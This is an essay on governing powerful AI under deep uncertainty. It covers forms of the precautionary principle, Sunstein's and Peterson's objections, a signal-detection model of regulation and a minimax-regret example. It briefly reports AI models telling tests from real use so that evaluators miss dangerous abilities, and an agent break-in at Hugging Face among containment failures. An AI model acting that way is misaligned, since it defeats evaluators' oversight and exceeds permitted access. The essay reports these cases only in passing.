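# The precautionary principle, minimax regret and the costs of inaction in governing powerful AI

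## The choice regulators face when a technology's effects are unknown

Governments often have to decide what to do about a technology before anyone knows what it will do. The problem is acute for artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a company wants to use data and computing power to train an AI system far more capable than any now in use. The government can allow the training, slow it down (for example, by capping the computing power used), or forbid it. Officials ask experts for the odds of disaster and of great benefit, but the experts disagree about both. People who argue for caution in this position often appeal to two ideas. The precautionary principle is a family of rules saying that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Minimax regret is a rule from decision theory for choosing among options when nobody can supply probabilities.

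In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts associated faster AI progress with both a higher risk of catastrophe and fewer deaths from disease. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's forecasts of benefits. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with slow progress, and 500,000 with rapid progress. These are conditional forecasts, though, and a world in which a government has deliberately slowed AI may differ from one in which progress happened to be slow.

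### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Under *risk*, as in roulette, one can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, one can still list the outcomes but has no basis for giving them probabilities. John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the price of copper twenty years ahead, where nobody can say how likely any particular price is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which one knows only that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20%.

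Under *deep uncertainty*, which is worse, nobody can credibly state the probabilities, and perhaps nobody can list the outcomes either. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes in its definition disagreement about how the system in question works and how to value the results. Another of Keynes's examples, the position of private wealth owners in the social system of 1970 as seen from decades earlier, fits better here than with the copper price. Forecasting it would have required a theory of how societies change, and people with different theories might have disagreed about what the possible outcomes were.

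*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to put AI in this last group. It argues that with the most advanced systems we are unsure what will happen and to whom, as well as how likely it is. Some harms may be ones nobody has thought of yet, and the paper concludes that it makes little sense to call these "risks", a word that implies some knowledge of the probabilities. How the technology will develop is also uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

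Experts do estimate the probability of an AI disaster, so one could object that regulators face ordinary risk with poor data. Sunstein quotes a reply from the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could certainly be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubts that anyone would act on it. The AI estimates are better grounded than that but still unreliable, as a comparison of two surveys from 2026 shows.

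*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists revise their estimates after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or higher. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about a lower bar, an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The two surveys would be compatible if the 18 risks nearly always occurred together or not at all, which is hard to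 believe of risks as varied as cyberattacks and false information. An official's view of the danger would therefore depend heavily on which panel they consulted.

This does not quite prove that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, since someone who trusts the narrower forecasts could put bounds on at least the chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein says only that Knightian uncertainty *potentially* bears on the problems AI raises. But the case for deep uncertainty gets stronger as the systems get more powerful.

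The most powerful systems in the debate are called *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Winter and Bullock (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. They think it is profoundly uncertain what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, and how society could best secure the benefits while limiting the dangers. One reason, they note, is that even an AI system's creators may at first be unaware of some of its abilities.

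Experts also disagree about whether AI will reach that scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to agriculture's or greater, and another 35% chance that it will be like electricity's. There is reason to treat these figures with caution. The median expert in the same survey predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

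### False alarms and missed warnings

A government that decides under these conditions can make two kinds of mistake. It can restrict a technology that is safe (a *false alarm*) or fail to restrict one that is harmful (a *missed warning*).

| | The technology is safe | The technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The government restricts it** | False alarm: people lose the benefits for nothing | The restriction prevents the harm |
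| **The government allows it** | People get the benefits | Missed warning: people suffer harm that a restriction could have prevented |

Leaded petrol is a clear case of a missed warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reports that many experts cautioned against it at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Leaded petrol was adopted anyway and spread to the rest of the world. The lead in children's blood fell only after governments began phasing it out, from the 1970s. The US made the opposite mistake in its response to swine flu in 1976. The danger turned out to be much smaller than officials had feared, and the measures they took caused some deaths.

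In a chapter of the European Environment Agency volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be genuine: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. Most of the others were real dangers, unresolved questions, alarms that had never led to regulation, or cases in which reducing one danger increased another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

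Their work is a good corrective to the habit of calling every restriction hysterical, but it cannot settle how often each error occurs. They started from cases that somebody had already alleged to be false alarms, and mistaken restrictions are harder to detect than mistaken approvals. A government that allows something harmful will eventually have victims to count, but one that forbids something safe may never find out, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the technology had gone ahead. Counts of proven false alarms will therefore tend to be too low, and the bias should be worst for technologies that nobody ever built.

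AI also fits the table less neatly than petrol does. One system might both speed up medical research and help someone design a weapon, which puts it in both columns. A government that slows development without forbidding it can make a little of each error, by delaying the benefits while still allowing some of the harm.

### Two meanings of inaction

Arguments about these errors often depend on what would be lost by doing nothing. "Doing nothing" can mean either that developers don't build the technology or that governments don't regulate it. These tend to have opposite effects, since a government that doesn't regulate AI will usually get more of it.

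People who want new rules use "inaction" to mean not regulating. Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025) looked back on two years in which the US Congress had convened experts and introduced several frameworks, with an unusual consensus that it must do something. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says it is uncertain whether those who foresee the most extreme dangers are right, but that if they are, the "costs for inaction" are extremely high. Fortune's commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) uses the word in the same sense when it criticizes "continued federal inaction on catastrophic risk".

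Opponents of restriction also warn of harm from inaction, which for them means not building the technology. The libertarian magazine Reason accuses lawmakers of losing sight of enormous possible gains. It cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which it says has cut the time for a prediction from years to hours and the cost of early-stage drug discovery by 30% to 70%. The favourite historical precedent is nuclear power. Winter and Bullock reject a pure free-market approach to AI, but they think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear energy too expensive to compete.

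One side is counting the people an unregulated system might harm, and the other is counting the patients who might die waiting for a drug. Both can be right because they are talking about different policies, and an estimate of one harm doesn't refute an estimate of the other.

The effect of a regulator's delay depends on the legal default. If developers may proceed unless a rule stops them, an official who waits for better data has in effect chosen not to regulate, and AI training continues. If developers must first obtain a licence, as drug makers must, waiting prevents them from building. Until 2023, US guidance to regulators suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but warned that delay also has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency would need the information it was waiting for in order to weigh those costs.

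Regulators do not always have to choose between leaving a technology unregulated and stopping people from building it. Winter and Bullock, for example, want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, legal authority and access to information about AI, and they expect this to have a negligible effect on innovation. Such a policy might not be enough, however.

### The Collingridge dilemma

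In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic reason not to simply wait until a technology's effects are clearer. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have invested, customers rely on the product, and other systems have grown up around it.

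Leaded petrol supports the part about control better than the part about knowledge. Experts in 1925 foresaw the harm but lacked influence over the decision, and it took most of a century for nearly every country to give up leaded petrol. So early ignorance is common but not inevitable, and some warnings are missed more because of who gets heard than because of what anyone could have known.

Both halves of the dilemma look troublesome for AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", legal institutions' inability to keep up with technological change, and observes that many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after its wide deployment. Regulators may also remain ignorant of AI's effects for longer than they did with earlier technologies. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests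 from real use, so testers can miss dangerous abilities before release. Meanwhile, the technology is becoming established, with at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

Rules can also become entrenched, which Collingridge's formula leaves out. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A government that regulates before it knows a technology's effects therefore cannot count on correcting a mistake easily.

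Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He recommended keeping several technical options open, making decisions easy to reverse, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite the dilemma engage little with the rest of his work. Collingridge's advice fits poorly with the way companies now build AI. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and he thought infrastructure on that scale would make a technology hard to steer.

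In late 2026, AI is somewhere between Collingridge's two stages, with evidence of harm arriving while the technology spreads. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) lists serious containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed over the summer. These include the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the state legislators Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) joined the calls for restraint in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*. The US government has begun to intervene, but mostly lightly. In a June executive order, it asked developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

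## The precautionary principle and the charge that it contradicts itself

The precautionary principle began as a reply to people who wanted proof before they would act. In the 1970s West Germany had acid rain, damaged forests and a polluted North Sea, and scientists could not say for certain which substances were responsible. Lawmakers restricted the suspected substances anyway, under the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of taking care in advance. Other governments took up the idea over the next three decades, though they did not all adopt the same rule.

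An early international version, in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), was strict. When people do not fully understand the harms that activities might cause, "the activities should not proceed". Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development, is much milder. It covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage", for which a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures".

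In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. Their statement calls for precautionary measures against any threat to health or the environment, does not mention their cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. People often quote only that part. The full text, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, also calls for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including "no action", meaning here not going ahead with the activity.

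The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) balances the freedom of people and firms against the need to reduce risk. Officials may act once a preliminary scientific evaluation gives them reasonable grounds for concern, according to IATP's *IFT Daily News* (2000). Their measures must meet six conditions, listed in EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*. A measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of both regulating and not regulating, review the measure as new data arrive, and be able to say who must produce the missing evidence.

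Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth in the United States, gave the bluntest wording of the principle in 2002. He wanted governments to prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

### Weak and strong forms

A precautionary rule has four parts: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, what remedy follows, and who has to prove what.

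| | Harm | Evidence | Remedy | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rio Declaration (1992)** | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| **Wingspread statement (1998)** | Any threat to health or the environment | Some doubt about cause and effect | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost | On whoever proposes the activity |
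| **European Commission (2000)** | Harm beyond the level of protection the EU has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern | Proportionate measures, open to review | On the producer, but only case by case |
| **Blackwelder (2002)** | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | No activity until proof of safety | On whoever proposes the activity, to the point of certainty |

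The *weak form* of the principle permits precaution under uncertainty (the Rio Declaration is the standard example). The *strong form* requires precaution until someone shows that the activity is safe. Blackwelder's rule is the pure case, and the Wingspread statement comes close but doesn't specify how much proof is enough. The Commission's version is weak by default, because in Europe the public normally has to show that a product is dangerous, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, officials can reverse the burden of proof for a particular product but not for products in general.

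For AI, the two forms have very different consequences. Under the weak form, a government may order safety tests on a new model before anyone has proved it dangerous, or it may decide that the tests cost too much. Under Blackwelder's rule, the developer would have to prove that a system with millions of users and many uses will do no significant damage, which is a higher standard of proof than criminal courts require for a murder conviction.

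The weak form rules out a bad argument that people really make, but it doesn't tell an official whether to restrict anything. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls the Rio wording a truism from a theoretical point of view, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending a cost-effective defence against a grave threat. In practice, people do demand it. In 1980 a US appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the lead industry, that regulators did not need a medical consensus that lead's effects were "clearly harmful to health". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, criticises opponents of AI regulation for using scientific uncertainty in much the same way.

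### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The strong form does seem to tell officials what to do. The best-known objection to it is that it only seems to. According to Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the strong form "leads in no direction at all". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The strong form forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, until someone shows that it is safe.
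2. Every course open to a government might cause serious harm. This includes a ban, and it includes inaction, by which Sunstein means leaving the activity unregulated.
3. Nobody can show in advance that any of these courses is safe.
4. So the strong form forbids every course open to the government, which nevertheless has to take one of them.

*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates the second premise with climate change. If governments fail to cut greenhouse gas emissions, many people will probably die. If they cut emissions, the economic and social changes might leave many people worse off. Both are serious harms, so a rule that ignores likelihood and cost forbids both policies.

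A defender of the strong form could reject the first premise. The Wingspread statement is about activities and their proponents, and a ban isn't obviously an "activity". If the rule applies only to people who build or sell things, it clearly requires stopping them. But it then leaves out anyone the ban might hurt, and it is hard to see why a principle meant to protect human health should do that. The strong form therefore either forbids everything or disregards some of the people who could be harmed, which seems to me the main strength of Sunstein's objection.

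Sunstein argues that people find guidance in the principle anyway because they dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains, tend to think of nature as benign, and worry most about hazards that come easily to mind (air travel more than heat waves). On his account, they therefore notice the danger from a new technology but miss the danger from restricting it. Many people may well reason this way, but that doesn't show that they are wrong about any particular technology.

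An AI system might be able to design vaccines but also help someone design a pathogen. If the developer releases it, a terrorist could use it to start a pandemic. If the government bans it, a natural pandemic could kill people whom a faster vaccine would have saved. The government could instead let only vetted laboratories use it, but a thief could still copy the system, and the restriction might exclude a laboratory that would have used it to find a vaccine. Nobody can prove any of these options safe, so the strong form forbids all three.

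Biologists have already had this argument about gain-of-function research, in which they give a pathogen new abilities, sometimes to learn how to defend against it. *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that under the Rio wording, uncertainty about accidents or misuse would not excuse ignoring those dangers, but the research could still go ahead. This weak form of the principle avoids paralysis here because it leaves the decision open.

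### Thresholds, proportionality and consistency

Most defenders of precaution want something in between, a rule that sometimes requires action but doesn't forbid everything. They usually start by requiring more evidence of a threat. The philosopher David Resnik's version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible, even if it isn't probable, when there are scientific arguments for it, such as a close precedent or a good fit with what scientists already know.

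A threshold of this kind removes much of the paralysis, because many of the harms one can imagine from a ban or a technology are purely speculative. It helps less with the vaccine system. Pandemics have killed millions of people and vaccines have saved millions, so the harm from a ban is plausible. Testers can investigate whether the system would help a terrorist, and if it would, both harms meet the threshold.

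Proportionality allows officials to choose measures short of a ban. The Commission accepts that a total ban may not be a proportionate response to every potential risk, though in some cases it may be the only one. For the vaccine system, officials might require the developer to block requests about dangerous pathogens, or require companies that sell DNA to check their orders. But to judge whether a measure is proportionate, officials have to compare its drawbacks with the harm it prevents. The more they rely on this comparison, the closer they come to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the less the principle itself affects their decision.

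The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring *consistency*, meaning that a version of the principle may not recommend a remedy that the same version would rule out. Suppose officials adopt a rule to restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. They must then judge the remedy by the same standard of evidence and the same level of harm. If banning the vaccine system could plausibly lead to a catastrophic pandemic, the rule can't recommend a ban. Screening DNA orders probably passes. Where several remedies pass, Steel would have officials choose the least costly.

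This prevents paralysis whenever some remedy passes. When none does, officials have to change the rule until at least one option passes, for example by requiring stronger evidence or considering only worse harms. Sunstein could reply that officials will then adjust the rule to get the answer they already wanted. I think that's a real danger, but a less serious problem than his original objection that the principle gives no guidance, since a rule that officials can adjust still gives some. His original objection refutes Blackwelder's rule, seriously weakens the Wingspread statement if officials read it literally, and does not defeat the Commission's version.

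### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a different argument against the principle in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved two theorems meant to show that no version of the principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions when some outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to trigger it. The proofs cover an official who can say that one outcome is more likely than another but can't assign them numerical probabilities.

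The second theorem is the more powerful of the two. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out its four conditions:

- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the official prefers the safer act. (This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.)
- **Trade-offs**, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition. Some non-negligible rise in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can be exactly offset by a better chance of a good non-fatal outcome in place of a mediocre one.
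- **Dominance.** If an act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the official does not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** The official can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

No set of preferences can satisfy all four conditions. The conflict comes mainly from the first two. Suppose that releasing the vaccine system makes an engineered pandemic somewhat more likely, but the medical benefits exactly make up for the added risk. The official is then indifferent between releasing it and not releasing it. If the rise in risk also counts as "sufficient", the precaution condition requires the official to prefer not releasing it, which contradicts that indifference.

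Allowing trade-offs only for increases in risk too small to count as sufficient does not solve the problem either. Stefánsson proved that, given a technical assumption about likelihoods, the official's preferences would no longer be transitive. For example, a developer might release ten AI models in a row. Each adds too little to the risk of catastrophe to trigger the principle, and each brings benefits that outweigh the added risk, so the official approves every release. But the ten additions together make a large increase in risk, so the same official would prefer no releases to all ten.

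One could instead ignore catastrophic risk as long as it stays below some threshold. That preserves transitivity, but Stefánsson found that it stops the official from judging policies one at a time, because several policies might each fall below the threshold and together exceed it. Strictly, the official would have to evaluate every policy and product they will ever consider in a single decision, which is impossible. In practice, a regulator who checks each AI model separately against a fixed risk limit could approve a combination that they would have rejected as a package.

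### The published answers to Peterson

Boyer-Kassem disputes the conditions of Peterson's proof, not its logic. The proof assumes that the official can list the possible outcomes, but many defenders of the principle think it matters most when nobody can. For example, nobody was worrying about the ozone layer when companies began to sell chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that turned out to damage it. AI may well be such a case of deep uncertainty, and if so, the proof would not apply to it. Stefánsson accepts this limitation but notes that nobody has yet formulated a plausible, precise decision rule for such cases, precautionary or otherwise. So the objection defends the principle against the proof but does not make the principle any more useful to an official.

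Boyer-Kassem also rejects the precaution condition, because it compares acts only by their single most likely fatal outcome. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and the repair team can try plan X or plan Y. To illustrate with invented numbers, plan Y has a 20% chance of killing the team, all from one scenario. Plan X could kill them in five different scenarios, each with a chance of about 6%, or 30% in total. Peterson's condition ranks plan X higher because 6% is less than 20%, but plan X is more likely to kill the team, and no sensible advocate of precaution would prefer it.

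This shows that Peterson stated the condition badly, but it doesn't rescue the principle. Stefánsson replies that one can restrict the condition to cases where each act has a single fatal outcome. Any full version of the principle should agree with the condition in those cases, so a contradiction there is enough to be a problem for the full version.

The dispute is therefore about trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem argues that a fatal outcome is by definition one that ordinary benefits can't make up for, so anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected the Archimedean condition. Steel objects more narrowly that, with only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", any judgement about which benefit would *precisely* offset a given risk is arbitrary.

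Steel's point matters little, because the proof does not need precision. Stefánsson needs to assume only that some benefit at least makes up for some non-negligible increase in risk. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, assumes even less. His version drops dominance and total order entirely, and allows that the official may be unable to compare some outcomes in likelihood or in value. The contradiction remains if, for even one pair of options, the official finds the riskier one acceptable although it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

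To escape, a defender has to say that no such pair exists. Stefánsson finds that too implausible to discuss at length, and points out that most people already support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because they want fewer traffic deaths and better diagnoses. I'm less sure that this example settles the question, since many of those people may not believe the warnings, in which case they haven't accepted a trade-off. Still, an official who would never accept any increase in catastrophic risk beyond the "sufficient" amount, whatever the benefit, holds an extreme view, and Peterson's critics have at least shown that a consistent believer in the principle would have to hold it.

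Peterson suggests keeping the principle as a guide to belief. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes an approach in which decision-makers prefer false alarms to missed warnings when they interpret evidence, and take all expert views into account. Considering every view is attractive when panels of AI experts disagree so much. But people who systematically give more weight to bad news will form a distorted picture of the world, and may make worse decisions as a result.

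Stewart prefers to weigh trade-offs first and apply precaution second. Officials would gather all the probability estimates they regard as permissible and keep any policy that has the highest expected value (the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability) on at least one of them. They would then use caution to choose among the remaining policies. This prevents them from choosing, out of caution, a policy that falls short of the best on every permissible estimate. If experts disagree enough, though, nearly every policy will survive the first stage, and the choice will depend mostly on caution.

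### A principle only for catastrophes

If the principle covers only catastrophes, much of Sunstein's objection no longer applies. Steel discusses a version in which governments should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which it could lead to a catastrophe. Restricting a technology usually raises prices and slows growth, which are real costs but not catastrophes, so only the technology triggers the principle. Sunstein later defended a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms, with attention to what the precautions cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies similar reasoning to human extinction from AI, arguing that because the scientific debate is unsettled, the threat "could thus, in theory, require precautionary regulation".

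With AI, however, restriction may itself do catastrophic harm. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, slow AI progress would mean over a million more deaths from disease in 2050 than rapid progress. If a million deaths count as a catastrophe, as they did for the Delphi panel, slow progress could be one too, and the principle no longer favours restriction. If only the death of a tenth of humanity counts, the disease deaths fall below the threshold and the principle favours restriction again. The principle gives no basis for choosing between these thresholds. Nor is it a good reason to exclude the disease deaths that they are not a single event, since deaths from malaria matter no less for being spread over a year.

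A more ambitious objection is that the benefits of AI may be as unbounded as the harms. Advanced AI might prevent an engineered pandemic or another disaster that would end civilisation. In that case, a ban could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, so by Steel's consistency test the principle cannot recommend it. Alternatively, AI might make the future far better without averting any disaster.

How much this second possibility matters depends on why extinction is bad. If it is bad mainly because billions of living people would die, missing out on a wonderful future is a different and lesser kind of loss, and the principle can treat the two differently. If extinction is bad mainly because it prevents all future value, permanently giving up an equally valuable future is just as bad. A defender of the catastrophe version should take the first view or explain why failing to gain so much value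 isn't a catastrophe.

The objection is strongest against a permanent ban. A government that restricts AI for five years may lose five years of benefits, including lives AI could have saved, but most of the benefits of a long future would still be available afterwards. Claims about benefits should also meet the same standard of evidence as claims about harms, so anyone who argues that AI might save civilisation should explain the mechanism, as should anyone who argues that AI might destroy it.

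### Regulation as signal detection

Industry groups have responded to the precautionary principle with an *innovation principle*, which the European Regulation and Innovation Forum has promoted since 2013. Under it, EU institutions would assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. On a modest reading, officials would only have to count the benefits that a false alarm would destroy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), an American think tank, went further, setting the innovation principle against precaution for AI and criticising policies "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios". In its strongest form the innovation principle resembles permissionless innovation, the policy of letting new technology proceed by default.

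In 2025 the economist Kim Kaivanto argued that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Kaivanto's model borrows from signal detection theory, which people use to decide, for example, when to count a blip on a radar screen as an aircraft.

Suppose a regulator has a safety test on which harmful products tend to score higher than safe ones. The test is noisy, so the scores overlap. Its *discriminability*, written d′, is the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe products, divided by the spread of scores within each group. A test with a d′ of zero can't distinguish harmful products from safe ones.

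The regulator restricts any product that scores above some cutoff. A low cutoff means more false alarms and a high one means more missed warnings. The cheapest cutoff depends on the ratio of the expected costs of the two errors:

R = (chance the product is safe × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of a missed warning)

Here the loss from an error is how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff is d′/2 + ln(R)/d′ standard deviations above the average safe score.

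Suppose, as an invented example, that the odds are ten to one that an AI product is safe, but a missed warning would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. R is then 1/100. With a poor test (d′ = 1), the best cutoff is about −4.1, and only one safe product in roughly 50,000 would score below it. The regulator may as well restrict the product without looking at its score. This is the zone for banning, and it corresponds to the weak precautionary principle because the evidence is poor, a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm, and waiting for a better test isn't worth it.

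With a much better test (d′ = 3) and the same stakes, the cutoff moves to about zero. Nearly half of safe products now pass, along with only about one in 800 harmful products. The test result matters, so the regulator should wait and monitor. If the stakes are reversed (R = 100) and the test is poor, almost no score is high enough to justify a restriction, so the regulator should allow the product. This zone corresponds to the weak innovation principle. The exact boundaries of the zones depend on how small a chance of a surprising score the regulator is willing to disregard.

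The model can also be used to answer Sunstein. To calculate R, a regulator must name a particular remedy and include the harm it causes in the costs. When governments phased out CFCs, for example, some of the replacements were more expensive, some proved toxic in animal tests, and some warmed the climate. Counting such harms raises R and makes a ban harder to justify. A remedy that falls in the zone for banning must still pass a cost-benefit test.

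All this works only if the losses are finite and people can compare them. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify a risk of extinction is in effect treating a missed warning as an infinite loss, and will want a ban whatever the evidence. The strong innovation principle has the opposite effect, so those two positions really are incompatible.

The inputs are a bigger problem for powerful AI. The regulator needs a probability that the system is harmful and a reasonable idea of both costs, and under deep uncertainty neither is available. Kaivanto acknowledges that interest groups would fight over every number. The model may help explain why the fight is so bitter. As d′ approaches zero, even a slight difference between the two expected costs can produce a ban or unconditional approval. People who don't trust the science will therefore split into two camps by which error they think is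 worse, with few left in the middle.

Kaivanto describes the principle as a patch for the habit, common in science, of fixing the rate of false alarms at 5% whatever the consequences. If scientists and officials all updated their probabilities on the evidence and weighed the consequences, they wouldn't need the patch. This is a coherent defence of the weak form, but it makes precaution a special case of minimising expected cost, so it is unclear what remains of the principle.

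Kaivanto's main practical example is the *regulatory sandbox*, in which a firm tests a product under supervision for a limited time and with a limited number of users. The limits cap the harm from a missed warning, which keeps the product in the zone for waiting, and the supervision improves the regulator's evidence. The EU's AI Act provides for such sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that they have two distinct purposes, getting products ready for market sooner and reducing risk under supervision. In Kaivanto's model, one sandbox can serve both.

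Sandboxes suit products with a known use. In 2024 the UK's medicines regulator opened one called AI Airlock for AI medical devices meant for the National Health Service. Officials can say who will use such a device and what happens if it fails. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. Some of its users will be careless and some malicious, and they can combine it with other tools in ways that neither the developer nor the regulator foresaw. If they can run it on their own computers, it will also cross borders easily. The regulator therefore can't work out how much harm either error would do, or cap that harm by limiting the trial. A hospital's vaccine-design tool could go through a sandbox, but officials would learn little from a successful trial about what other people might do with the underlying model.

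## Minimax regret compared with worst-case and expected-value reasoning

Unlike Kaivanto's model, some decision rules work without probabilities. The best known is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed the book a year later. He objected that maximin considers only the worst possible outcome and suggested minimax regret instead. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out both rules alongside the older rule of maximising expected value.

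All three rules start from a list of options, a list of states (the ways the world might turn out), and a payoff w(c, s) for each option c in each state s.

- **Expected value.** Give each state a probability π(s). Choose the option with the highest Σ π(s) × w(c, s), which is its average payoff weighted by probability.
- **Maximin.** Find each option's lowest payoff, min w(c, s), across all the states. Choose the option whose lowest payoff is highest.
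- **Minimax regret.** An option's regret in a state is max w(d, s) − w(c, s), where the maximum is the best payoff that any available option d achieves in that state. Find each option's largest regret across all the states, and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a government has three options for advanced AI. Fast leaves developers free to go as quickly as they can, Pace limits how fast capabilities advance, and Stop forbids further development. The table therefore includes both kinds of inaction, not regulating (Fast) and not building (Stop). The payoffs are invented.

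| | AI is dangerous | AI is benign | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| **Pace** | −20 | 70 | −20 | 30 |
| **Stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin picks Stop, because its worst payoff is 0 and the others can do worse. Minimax regret instead compares each option with the best one in each state. If AI is dangerous, Stop is best, so Fast has a regret of 100 and Pace a regret of 20. If AI is benign, Fast is best, so Stop has a regret of 100 and Pace a regret of 30. Minimax regret picks Pace, because its largest regret is 30, compared with 100 for both Fast and Stop.

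Expected-value reasoning requires a probability of danger, p. On average, Fast is worth 100 − 200p, Pace is worth 70 − 90p, and Stop is worth 0. Fast is best if p is below about 27%, Pace is best between about 27% and 78%, and Stop is best above that.

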